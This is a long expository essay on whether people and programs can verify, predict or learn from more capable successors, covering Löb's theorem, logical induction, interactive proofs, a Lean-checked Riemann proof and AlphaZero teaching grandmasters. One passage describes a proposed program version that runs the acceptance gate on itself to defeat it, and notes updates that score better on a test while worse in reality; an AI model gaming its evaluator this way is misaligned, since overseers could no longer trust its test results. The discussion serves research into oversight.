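So unless T can already prove P, it cannot prove that its own proof of P would be correct. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P", and add "not P" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove P. But if T does not prove P, adding "not P" to it causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. "Not P" therefore contradicts T, which means T proves P.

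Now suppose that both railway programs use T:

1. By reading the new program's code, the old program proves that if the new program gives an order, then T proves that order safe.
2. To approve the new program, the old one needs to prove that if the new program gives an order, that order is safe.
3. The natural way to get there is to prove, for every order, that if T proves the order safe, then it is safe.
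4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about an order only if T already proves that order safe.
5. So T would have to prove every possible order safe, including one that sends two trains towards each other on the same track.
6. T presumably also proves that order unsafe. In that case T contradicts itself, and its proofs are worthless.

The old program could add the assumption that everything T proves is true. The resulting stronger system could approve a successor that used T, but not one that used the stronger system itself, for the same reason as before. Each successor is meant to be an improvement, but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the result as a series of agents, each with a weaker logic than the one that built it.

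None of this requires the new program to be alien, or even to be more intelligent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent cannot affirm the soundness of its own reasoning before the change either. The railway program could not use this route to approve even an exact copy of itself. People are in much the same position. An engineer cannot prove that all her reasoning is sound, but she can still reasonably rely on a colleague with the same training. Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove, but good evidence usually falls short of proof anyway.

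*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* makes the related criticism that an agent's proofs about the world are no more certain than statistical estimates, because they depend on assumptions about how likely different environments are and how reliable the agent's memory is. This seems right about railways, where a proof of safety is no use if a signal has rusted, but it does not solve the logical problem.

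### Ways round the obstacle

One remedy is to weaken the logic of knowledge. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs, and offers two weaker logics that avoid this. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed endless series of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of strength. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* calls these constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor". It also suggests letting the new agent think but not act, so that the old agent still makes the decision.

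Another remedy is to replace proof with probability, though Soares and Fallenstein reported in 2014 that many of the same obstacles carried over to early probabilistic logics. Two years later, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a more successful method, *logical induction*, which gives every mathematical sentence a probability and revises these probabilities as it computes more. The probabilities can be read as prices for bets that pay 1 if the sentence is true. The method must set these prices so that nobody using an efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

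Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner comes to trust its later self. Roughly, if it supposes that its later self will give a sentence a probability above 0.9, it already gives the sentence a probability of about 0.9 or more on that supposition, without needing to know what the later self will have worked out. This is close to what the railway program needed.

However, this result does not settle the question of successors. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with no practical limit on how long that takes, and the method is far too slow to use. The later self also runs the same method, so the result does not cover a successor that reasons in a new way. And it concerns beliefs, whereas the railway needs good orders. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up exact self-verification for approximate trust over a limited period.

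Testing candidates has limits too. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider an automatic gate that must accept or reject each proposed new version of a program. They show that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else. In their simplest example, a program scores 1 if it prints 1, and otherwise scores 0. The current version scores 0. The proposed version contains a copy of the gate, runs it on itself and does the following:

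- If the gate accepts it, it prints 0, so the gate has accepted something that is no improvement.
- If the gate rejects it, it prints 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

Randomizing the gate does not help, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Moser and colleagues prove a similar result for a search that only has to find one improvement among the proposals.

A cautious gate can still guarantee that it never accepts a bad version, for example by rejecting everything. A more useful gate could accept only versions that come with a proof of improvement it can check. But no gate can guarantee both that it never accepts a bad version and that it never misses an improvement. Both guarantees become possible if the gate has to consider only a fixed number of proposals and judges them by a test of limited length, but they then apply only to the test score. Moser and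 colleagues construct a series of updates in which each version does better on the test than the last and worse in reality.

### Limits on every thinker

The same trick limits a successor if the successor is a program. Suppose it has to predict whether a small program will print 0 or 1, and the small program can run the successor's prediction method and print the opposite. Any prediction the successor makes will be wrong, and anyone who can read a digit can see the error. The successor can avoid this only by not answering or by preventing the small program from running its method. Popper said he had proved a related claim, that no scientific predictor can predict its own future results.

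People can therefore predict some things a successor will not do without understanding how it thinks. These predictions are only as reliable as their assumptions. The result about the small program is a theorem, and a successor with a different conceptual framework could not make its prediction correct by describing the digit differently. But the theorem covers only methods that an ordinary computer can carry out, so it would not apply to a successor with an oracle.

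Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, gives further limits. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to play perfect chess grows exponentially as the board gets larger. This result applies to any computer, but it sets no definite limit on how well a successor could play on the ordinary board. Other supposed limits, such as the difficulty of breaking most modern codes, are conjectures. Experts believe them largely because nobody has found a fast method, and a successor might well find one.

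The larger pattern may be predictable even when the details are not. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. For some of these systems, the only known way to find the exact state of every cell is to run them step by step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found simpler rules that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some such systems without tracking each cell. A successor might be predictable in the same way, though nobody has shown this.

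Physical law looks like the most useful source of limits. Michael Nielsen, another participant in the 1998 discussion, proposed using it to rule out some possible futures. If nothing can travel faster than light, a successor that starts on Earth cannot reach a star four light years away in less than four years, whatever its concepts are. The apparent absence of alien visitors is weak evidence for the light-speed limit, since faster-than-light travel would make their absence harder to explain.

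But people believe in particular physical laws because of the framework they now have, and earlier generations were confident of laws that turned out to have exceptions. A chemist in 1850 would have said that nobody could ever turn lead into gold. Physicists at CERN have since made trillionths of a gram of gold from lead by sending lead nuclei very close past one another at almost the speed of light. The chemist was right that no chemical reaction can turn lead into gold, but he wrongly assumed that reactions were the only way to change one metal into another.

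## Checking and learning from results one could not have produced

People who cannot predict what a successor with a different way of thinking will produce may still be able to check it afterwards, and perhaps learn from it. For example, a chemist in 1850 could not have turned lead into gold, but he could have tested a yellow lump that someone brought him with nitric acid, which dissolves lead but not gold.

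Arithmetic has simpler cases. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051, most people would try dividing by the primes in order, and 22 of them fail before 83 works. But anyone can confirm that 8051 = 83 × 97 with a single multiplication. Carl Pomerance, who later invented a fast method for factoring large numbers, recalled in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996) that he met this problem in a school competition and ran out of time looking for a clever method. One such method is to notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The same multiplication checks the answer whether the finder used this trick, tried the primes in order or did something nobody else could follow.

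Many claims have no such short check. If a successor said that the first player could force a win from some position in a board game, the obvious proof would list a reply to everything the opponent might do. For a large board, that list would be too long for anyone to read.

### Questioning a stronger prover

In the 1980s, computer scientists found that a checker can test some claims of this sort by asking questions. In an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker that a claim is true. The prover may be lying, and the checker has little time but can make random choices.

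Suppose a colour-blind man has two socks that look identical to him, and his wife says that one is red and the other green. He shows her one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the socks. Then he shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If she can see a difference, she will always know, but if she is guessing, her chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers would therefore give him excellent evidence of a difference that he cannot see, though he would not learn what the difference is like.

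A similar method works for calculations far too long for the checker to carry out. For example, a formula built by adding and multiplying 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, has about 10³⁰ possible settings of those variables. The prover claims to know the sum of the formula's values over all these settings.

1. The prover sends a short formula in the first variable alone, and says that it gives the total over all settings of the other 99.
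2. The checker puts in 0 and then 1, and makes sure that the two results add up to the claimed total.
3. The checker replaces the first variable with a random number from a very large range, and asks the prover to justify the resulting value in the same way, using the second variable.
4. After 100 rounds, every variable has a number, and the checker works out the original formula once.

If the claimed total is false, the true short formula would fail the second step, so the prover has to send a false one. Two different formulas of this kind give the same value at only a few numbers, so a random number will almost certainly leave the prover with another false value to justify. This continues until the last round, when the checker can calculate the right value and see that the prover's is false.

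In 1990, Adi Shamir used this method to prove that a quick checker can test the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer took. One such problem is working out which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A successor could therefore convince a person that a position was lost without the person understanding why. The method depends on the prover being unable to foresee the random choices. In the sock test, a wife who could see behind her husband's back would pass even if both socks were red.

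### Seventeen million lines of proof

In November 2026, people checked a proof that was too long for any of them to read. Bernhard Riemann had suggested in 1859 that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every point where the *zeta function* equals zero lies on one line in the plane of complex numbers. These points determine how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of Riemann's hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments that a computer can check. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog.

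Human referees are much slower. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* mentions a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Mathematicians he had shown it to months earlier were still working through it. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* describes how Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced in 1998 that they had proved that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than in a greengrocer's pile of oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees would say only that they were 99 percent sure of the proof. Hales then organised a computer check, which took until 2014.

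In Lean, a large program expands the written proof into very small logical steps, and a much smaller program, the *kernel*, checks that each step follows the rules. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts add up without knowing the business. The check also doesn't depend on the proof's writer being reliable. AI models make mistakes, but the kernel would have rejected the proof if one of Claude's steps had been wrong.

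The kernel could have a bug. Volunteers therefore ran the proof through several other checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. This guarantee assumes the axioms of set theory, which cannot prove their own consistency, but mathematicians take the same risk with almost every other theorem. The volunteers also ran the checks on an export that contained only the logical steps, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Andrew Sutherland, who checked the proof at MIT, put the chance of a problem at about zero.

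### What the theorem says

Proof checkers guarantee that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to judge whether the statement means what they think it means. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis says that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. Excluding 1 looks odd because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one and the statement excludes that point.

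A small slip in the statement could have made the theorem worthless. If it had covered only points whose real part is greater than 1, it would still have looked like a claim about where the zeros are. But the zeta function has no zeros in that region, so the statement would have been trivially true, and Lean would have accepted a short proof of it.

There is little reason to worry about this in Riemann's case. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis before anyone had a proof, and specialists had examined Mathlib's version carefully. Two separate programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, was more controversial. Lean's check shows that the proof is valid, but Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores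 de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians were debating whether it answers the original question.

A successor's proof might rely on definitions that no human could understand, but Lean's kernel would still check those steps. If the last line was about prime numbers, people would know what the successor had proved. If it used the successor's own concepts, they would know that it followed from the axioms but have very little idea what it was about. They could use Lean to replace each definition with more basic symbols, but might still understand the result no better than the child understood the long checkmate.

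### Reading the proof afterwards

Certifying the Riemann proof did not make anyone understand it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he released it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". According to International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he named higher-rank automorphic forms as one subject he knew too little about. He also credited Claude with the idea for the right length of a chain of constructions called theta lifts.

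The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that people prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Understanding AI wrote soon after the announcement that the proof was too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contained such ideas. People could represent the proof, in Vlerick and Boudry's sense, before they could grasp it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers are trying to turn the code into explanations that specialists can follow.

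Much of the difficulty may come from the proof's length. At fifty lines a page, it would fill 340,000 pages, and someone who read thirty pages a day would need 31 years to finish it. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has published a draft that explains its methods to other mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Techno-Science points out that somebody may also find a much shorter proof.

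The proof also draws on subjects that mathematicians have studied for decades. As far as anyone can tell, it differs from human mathematics in degree and not in kind. It is good evidence that people can check results they failed to find, but weaker evidence about whether they could learn from a mind very unlike theirs.

### Teaching grandmasters

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for chess ideas that people did not have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

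AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into long lists of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a set of weights for the numbers in one of these lists, which gives every position a score. They searched for concepts in four steps:

1. They picked out positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.
2. In each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero rated best with others that it rated worse. They then computed the simplest set of weights that consistently separated the best continuation from the rest.
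3. They tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the moves it called for. This requirement eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.
4. They removed another 27.1 percent of the remainder because those concepts were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

Schut and colleagues kept only 17 or 18 of every thousand candidate concepts, selecting them for being teachable before any grandmaster saw them. Many of the rejected concepts may have been too familiar rather than too strange, but the experiment cannot show how much of what AlphaZero has learned is beyond people.

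The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world title holders. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, with no names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

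| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Overall, the players went from 25 to 47 percent. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

The experiment had no control group, so it is hard to say what caused the improvement. A control group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions, or just done a second round of puzzles. Some of the gain may have come from practice, from easier puzzles in the second set, or from learning to expect unnatural-looking moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility, but think it less likely with players who already look for unobvious moves. When they made this kind of comparison with programs, a student program improved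 much more from a concept's own examples than from random positions. For people, they claim only a proof of concept, which seems right, since there were only four players and each studied different concepts.

One grandmaster went from none out of four to two out of four on a concept that shows what these ideas are like. In one puzzle, the grandmaster immediately put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which tempts Black to chase it with a pawn, and only then withdrew it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move slightly weakens Black's king, and White can then give up a queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Grandmasters know each of these ideas separately, so the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines them. This fits with an earlier paper by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found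 that many human chess concepts could be recovered from the program's network.

Some lessons failed. In a preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues describe a concept that involves valuing space on the board above captured pieces. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another puzzle afterwards. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect the players fell back on strategies they knew better.

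### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go provides much more data, though not from an experiment. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) graded more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021 by comparing each with the move a strong Go program would have played. The quality of human moves rose significantly after programs overtook people. Professionals also played new moves more often, and these tended to be better than new moves had been before.

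So people can improve by studying a player they could not beat. They may not have acquired its concepts, though, because a professional can memorise good openings from a program without seeing why they are good. The grades also depend on the program's judgement, which is a sensible standard because the program wins, but not an infallible one. Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues showed in 2022 that adding a few meaningless moves to a game could make strong Go programs blunder in ways a beginner would notice.

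### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think that nobody has yet understood the general idea behind AlphaGo's 37th move, and they propose inventing new words for such ideas. OpenAI used the name "sentiment neuron" for a single unit in a neural network that responded to whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues prefer a label like "sentiment-M", with M for machine, because the familiar word encourages people to assume that the machine's concept is the same as theirs.

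They also tested a way of adding words to a language model, which represents every word it uses as a list of numbers. They gave a new word its own list and adjusted only those numbers until the word had the desired effect in a prompt. Two of their words stood for human concepts, the length of an answer and the variety among several answers. A third stood for whatever the model itself treats as a good answer, so that people could use the word in a request and study the answers.

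A word like this lets people refer to a machine's concept without understanding it, much as Richardson suggested borrowing "flurg" from the angels. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and expect new words to help only with concepts just beyond what a learner can already understand. In Carey's account of bootstrapping, a child learning to count also starts with words that do not yet mean anything to her, but adults can correct her mistakes, while nobody can yet correct a person who misunderstands "sentiment-M".

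*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, a follow-up later in 2025 by Hewitt, Kim and two colleagues, asked models to explain the new words in ordinary English. It tested each explanation by putting it in a prompt in place of the word. Some explanations that worked were what the paper calls "machine-only synonyms", words that seem unrelated to a human reader but produce similar behaviour in the model. People can therefore confirm that an explanation works without understanding it.

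### Tasks without an answer key

People decided what would count as success in factoring, proof and chess before any machine took part. AlphaZero may evaluate chess positions differently from people, but it wins by the same rules. A successor to our way of thinking might also change the standards. Followers of Descartes could check Newton's predictions of where a planet would be, but they did not think a correct prediction settled whether he had explained anything.

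Even when the standards stay the same, many tasks have no quick test. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI systems do on tasks whose success is easy to verify and how well they do on open-ended tasks. When the researchers had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research on AI, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This gap in what AI systems can do is connected to what people can check. Developers can train a system on millions of attempts at a task if a computer can grade them, while expert reviewers can read only a few papers each.

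Better systems will not necessarily make checking easier. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* observes that more challenging tasks are often harder to evaluate. Its example is a building whose structural calculations look fine but which collapses in the first storm.

If reviewers reject a paper by one of today's AI agents, it is probably because the paper is bad. If a successor to these agents wrote the paper, reviewers might be unable to tell whether it was bad or they lacked the concepts to see its merits. They could wait to see whether its predictions came true. This would work for a paper about the weather or a new alloy, but less well for a proposal about how people should live, since people could agree on all its effects and still disagree about whether it had been a good idea.

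## Experiences one has not had

If a successor proposed that people change themselves to live as it does, most people would want to know, before agreeing, what it is like to live that way. They might not find out even if they mastered every concept the successor uses, because some knowledge seems to come only from experience.

### Bats and colours

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Nagel holds that an organism is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. Bats find their way in the dark by shrieking and listening for the echoes, and people have no sense like this. A person can imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but that tells them only what it would be like for *them* to behave like a bat. Nagel is sure that bats have experiences, but he thinks people cannot know what they are like. He expects that experience also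 exists on other planets, in forms that nobody here could imagine.

Frank Jackson (1982) makes a related argument in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* about an imaginary scientist named Mary. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from a black-and-white television. When she leaves and sees something red, it seems obvious to Jackson that she learns something. She already knew all the physical facts, so he concludes that some facts are not physical.

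Jackson also imagined a man, Fred, who sees two colours where everyone else sees only red. Fred can sort ripe tomatoes into two piles, and he makes the same piles again after someone mixes them up. Lecture notes on the *knowledge argument* explain that people could know all the physical facts about Fred's vision and still not know what his experiences are like. Fred resembles a successor more closely than Mary does, because Mary only has to leave her room to see colour, whereas other people would need a different eye or brain to see Fred's extra colour.

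David Lewis thought that Mary gains no new information about the world. His *What Experience Teaches* (1988) argues that knowing what an experience is like is an ability to remember, imagine and recognise it. Mary would then be like someone who has read everything about whistling and at last learns to whistle. Wolfgang Schwarz points out that Lewis does let her learn one fact, that she is now seeing colours, which she could not have known earlier because it was not yet true. In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson later gave up his own argument and came to think that someone could in principle deduce the redness of red from enough physical information about our world.

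If Jackson's original view is right, nobody could learn every fact about a successor's experience by studying its body and behaviour. If Lewis is right, people could know all these facts and lack only the ability to imagine the experience, though they might need a different brain to gain that ability.

Neither view rules out predicting what a successor will do. Mary knows how light from the sky leads someone to say "The sky is blue", so she can predict that people will say it even if she has never seen blue herself. A successor may also have no experiences to know about. The river-keeper might control its sluices without experiencing anything, and Nagel admits that it is very hard to say what counts as evidence of experience, even in simple organisms.

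Deciding whether an unfamiliar life would be good seems harder, because how good a life is depends partly on how it feels.

### Paul's argument

In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, L. A. Paul (2019) summarises her 2014 book using a choice about whether to become a vampire. Dracula gives you one chance to become one. You would gain new powers, give up the sun and drink blood. A friend who has already accepted tells you that he is very happy and that you will be too, but that you have to become a vampire to understand why. In a talk, *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) had the vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals, so that the wrongness of killing people would not decide the choice.

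Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if a person can learn what it is like only by having it. It is *personally transformative* if it changes what the person cares about most. A *transformative experience* is both. Paul thinks that many people make a choice about such an experience when they decide whether to have a first child.

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, starts from ordinary decision theory. It tells people to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total, its *expected value*. Her argument then runs:

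1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least a rough value for each outcome.
2. If she is choosing by what her life would be like, these values depend on what the outcomes would be like for her.
3. She cannot know beforehand what an epistemically transformative experience would be like.
4. So she cannot rationally give such an outcome even a rough value.
5. So she cannot rationally choose in this way, either for the experience or against it.

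The conclusion also applies to someone who turns Dracula down because she thinks being a vampire would be horrible. She may be right, but Paul would call that a lucky guess. The argument does not cover people who choose for other reasons, such as a king who needs an heir. It also does not directly cover people deciding whether to create a successor, since they would not live its life.

Paul considers whether rules for choosing without probabilities could help. A cautious diner in an unfamiliar restaurant might compare the worst possible outcome of each dish and order the steak. However, she must still assign values to those outcomes, which she can do only because she has eaten steak and bad seafood before. Someone who has never tasted anything like the Australian spread Vegemite has no such values. She could list "it tastes delicious" and "it tastes disgusting" as possible outcomes, but Paul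 says she would not know how delicious or how disgusting.

The fourth step is the doubtful one. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Most people do not know what a year in solitary confinement is like, but they know that it is bad. They could also rationally refuse an offer of a couple of dollars to undergo torture.

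Dougherty and colleagues also think the argument would rule out too much. A woman who accepts a first date has some small chance of one day having a child with the man. If she could not assign a value to parenthood, she could not calculate the expected value of the date. Almost every decision has some chance of leading to a new kind of experience, so almost no decision would be rational. This seems a good reason to reject the fourth step as a general rule, though it does not show how people should find the values in hard cases.

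### Calculating with unknown values

In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests that people treat their future values as another uncertain fact about the world. He divides each possible state of the world into finer ones that also specify how much the person would value each outcome. The person then assigns probabilities to these finer states and calculates expected utility as usual.

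Suppose you give the rest of your human life a value of 1. You think there is a 0.3 chance that you would value life as a vampire at 10, and a 0.7 chance that you would value it at −2. The expected value of accepting is

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−2) = 3 − 1.4 = 1.6.

This is more than 1, so you should accept, and you can work this out without knowing what blood tastes like to a vampire. With these values, accepting is better whenever the chance of the good outcome is above 0.25.

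The method needs some basis for the 0.3. Dougherty and colleagues describe three sources of evidence: what other people say about the experience, how they behave, and how closely it resembles experiences one has had. In one of their examples, Mary reads about a fairground closet that gives visitors an extremely rare experience. Thousands have tried it, and all of them valued it greatly. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet but has excellent evidence that she would be glad to have gone in. If half of the people who eat durian, a strong-smelling fruit, like it and half feel slightly sick, she should put her own chance of liking it at about half.

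Averages can mislead people who are unusual in some way that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* uses childbirth to explain this point, made by Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who refuse an epidural do. A woman who might refuse one cannot assume she has a one-in-two chance of finding it miraculous. Perhaps nobody knows which traits separate people who would be happy as parents or vampires from those who would not.

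Paul has a different objection. She cites surveys in which parents report no more well-being than people without children, and sometimes less. If Sally has always believed that a child would make her happy, it seems bizarre to Paul for Sally to decide against having one because of an average. Paul wants people to choose *authentically*, by assessing their own preferences from their own point of view, and she thinks Sally would be ignoring hers.

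Pettigrew replies that Sally would be using the survey to find out about herself. If she learned that the parents surveyed disagreed with her about everything else, she would stop relying on their answers. She would have no reason to stop if she were simply deferring to the majority. He seems right, since a man who asks his friends about a film before buying a ticket is still choosing by his own taste.

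### Whose values count

A friend's happiness as a vampire is less convincing evidence for becoming one if the change itself made him approve of vampires. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, asks readers to imagine that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy is content afterwards. A person could then be almost certain that she would be content too, but this would be a poor reason to have the operation. She can predict how she would judge the result later, but doubts whether that judgement should guide her now.

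Paul thinks that people who choose a transformative experience rationally and authentically do so partly to discover who they will become, and that those who refuse may do so to stay who they are. This describes how some people choose, but it gives little help in telling good changes from bad ones, since someone could be just as curious about life after a lobotomy.

Standard decision theory has no rule for which values a person should use when she knows that hers will change. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) observes that present values seem right in some cases, future values in others, and a mixture in others. A man who is about to get drunk should plan his evening by what he wants now, not by what he will want when drunk, but if he shops for dinner after a large lunch, he should buy what he will want later.

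Pettigrew's formal answer is to take a weighted sum of the values a person has at different times. Suppose you now give life as a vampire 0 and life as a human 6. If you became a vampire you would give your new life 10, and if you stayed human your values would not change. Let *w* be the weight of your later values and 1 − *w* the weight of your present ones. The two options then have these values:

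- becoming a vampire: 0 × (1 − *w*) + 10 × *w* = 10*w*;
- staying human: 6 × (1 − *w*) + 6 × *w* = 6.

A person should accept only if *w* is above 0.6. If present and later values count equally, becoming a vampire scores 5 and the person should refuse.

Pettigrew admits that choosing the weights is the hard part. If every moment of life had the same weight, a person deciding whether to become an immortal vampire would have to give her present values almost no weight, because her centuries as a vampire would far outnumber her decades as a human. He considers giving less weight to future values the more they differ from present ones. This would let a left-wing voter disregard the right-wing values she may later hold, but it would also let people dismiss parenthood just because they are not yet parents. Appealing to the values a person would like to have does not settle the matter, because those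 can change too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections that Paul made in 2022 to a later version of Pettigrew's view. It treats a person's future selves like other people, whose preferences she has to combine with her own, and it needs a common scale for the preferences of different selves. In the example above, nobody has shown that the vampire's 10 represents a higher value than the human's 6. The encyclopedia also retells a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit about a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune. He tells his wife that if he ever loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He would presumably give his later values no weight, however content the rich man turned out to be.

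### Reasoning towards a value

The philosopher Agnes Callard doubts that people usually acquire new values through a single decision. In *Aspiration*, she describes a long process of learning to care about something, such as music or politics. A woman who sets out to appreciate classical music cannot yet hear most of what makes it worth the effort, but she can tell that she is missing something and wants to improve.

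Callard calls the woman's reason for continuing *proleptic*, meaning that she knows it is a defective version of a reason she expects to grasp later. *Proleptic Reasons* explains that such a reason cannot be reduced to satisfying desires she already has. If she went to concerts only to impress a colleague, she could stop once the colleague was impressed.

*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) poses a dilemma about new values. If they follow from a person's old values, she has not really changed, but if they do not, it is hard to see how the change was her own doing. The idea of aspiration is meant to avoid this dilemma by describing values in between the two cases. Someone who aspires to appreciate music, for example, already cares about it a little and knows that she does not yet value it properly.

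Callard's account fits a person who learns to love opera over years better than one who must decide by midnight whether to accept Dracula's offer to become a vampire. In a passage quoted in DemystifySci's *become your future self*, she also calls aspirants "characteristically needy people", because they know that their grasp of the value they seek is inadequate and so need teachers and helpers.

### Going first

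All these replies are weaker for the first person to undergo a change. Nick Bostrom has argued that people could have reason to want to become posthuman, but no one has yet done so. The first person to consider it would have no satisfied predecessors to ask, no surveys to consult, and no friend who had already changed to observe.

Pettigrew's calculation still works in the sense that anyone can put numbers into it. But if nothing supports a chance of 0.3 over one of 0.2, nothing supports accepting over refusing, because the answer changes at 0.25. The result also depends on which outcomes a person has thought of. Suppose she moves one percentage point of probability from the mildly bad outcome to a disaster with a value of −100:

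0.3 × 10 + 0.69 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.62.

Staying human is now better, although she has changed her view of what will probably happen very little.

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, argue that someone facing a transformative experience may not even know what the possible outcomes are. She can add a "catch-all" to her list for whatever she has left out. To value it, she should make her best guess at how a version of herself who was more aware but otherwise the same would judge it.

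A guess about an experience one has not had would normally rely on people who have had it, but Steele and Stefánsson also suggest looking at similar decisions in the past. A person might have noticed, for example, that the surprises after a change of career are sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad. This kind of evidence can be used even when no one has had the new experience, but she has to decide which past decisions are similar. Becoming posthuman could resemble emigrating or having experimental brain surgery. The comparison with emigrating might suggest that she would adapt, while the comparison with surgery would suggest a serious risk of lasting harm.

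A familiar experience is a better guide to a new one when the two differ only slightly. A person who has eaten green and red grapes can reasonably expect a yellow one to taste much the same. Someone who sees millions of shades could expect Fred's extra colour to be pleasant or dull, and probably not agonising. She would have less basis for predicting what a bat's sonar is like, and almost none if the change affected what pleasure and pain are like. Lewis noted that being told Vegemite tastes a bit like Marmite does not help someone who has tasted neither.

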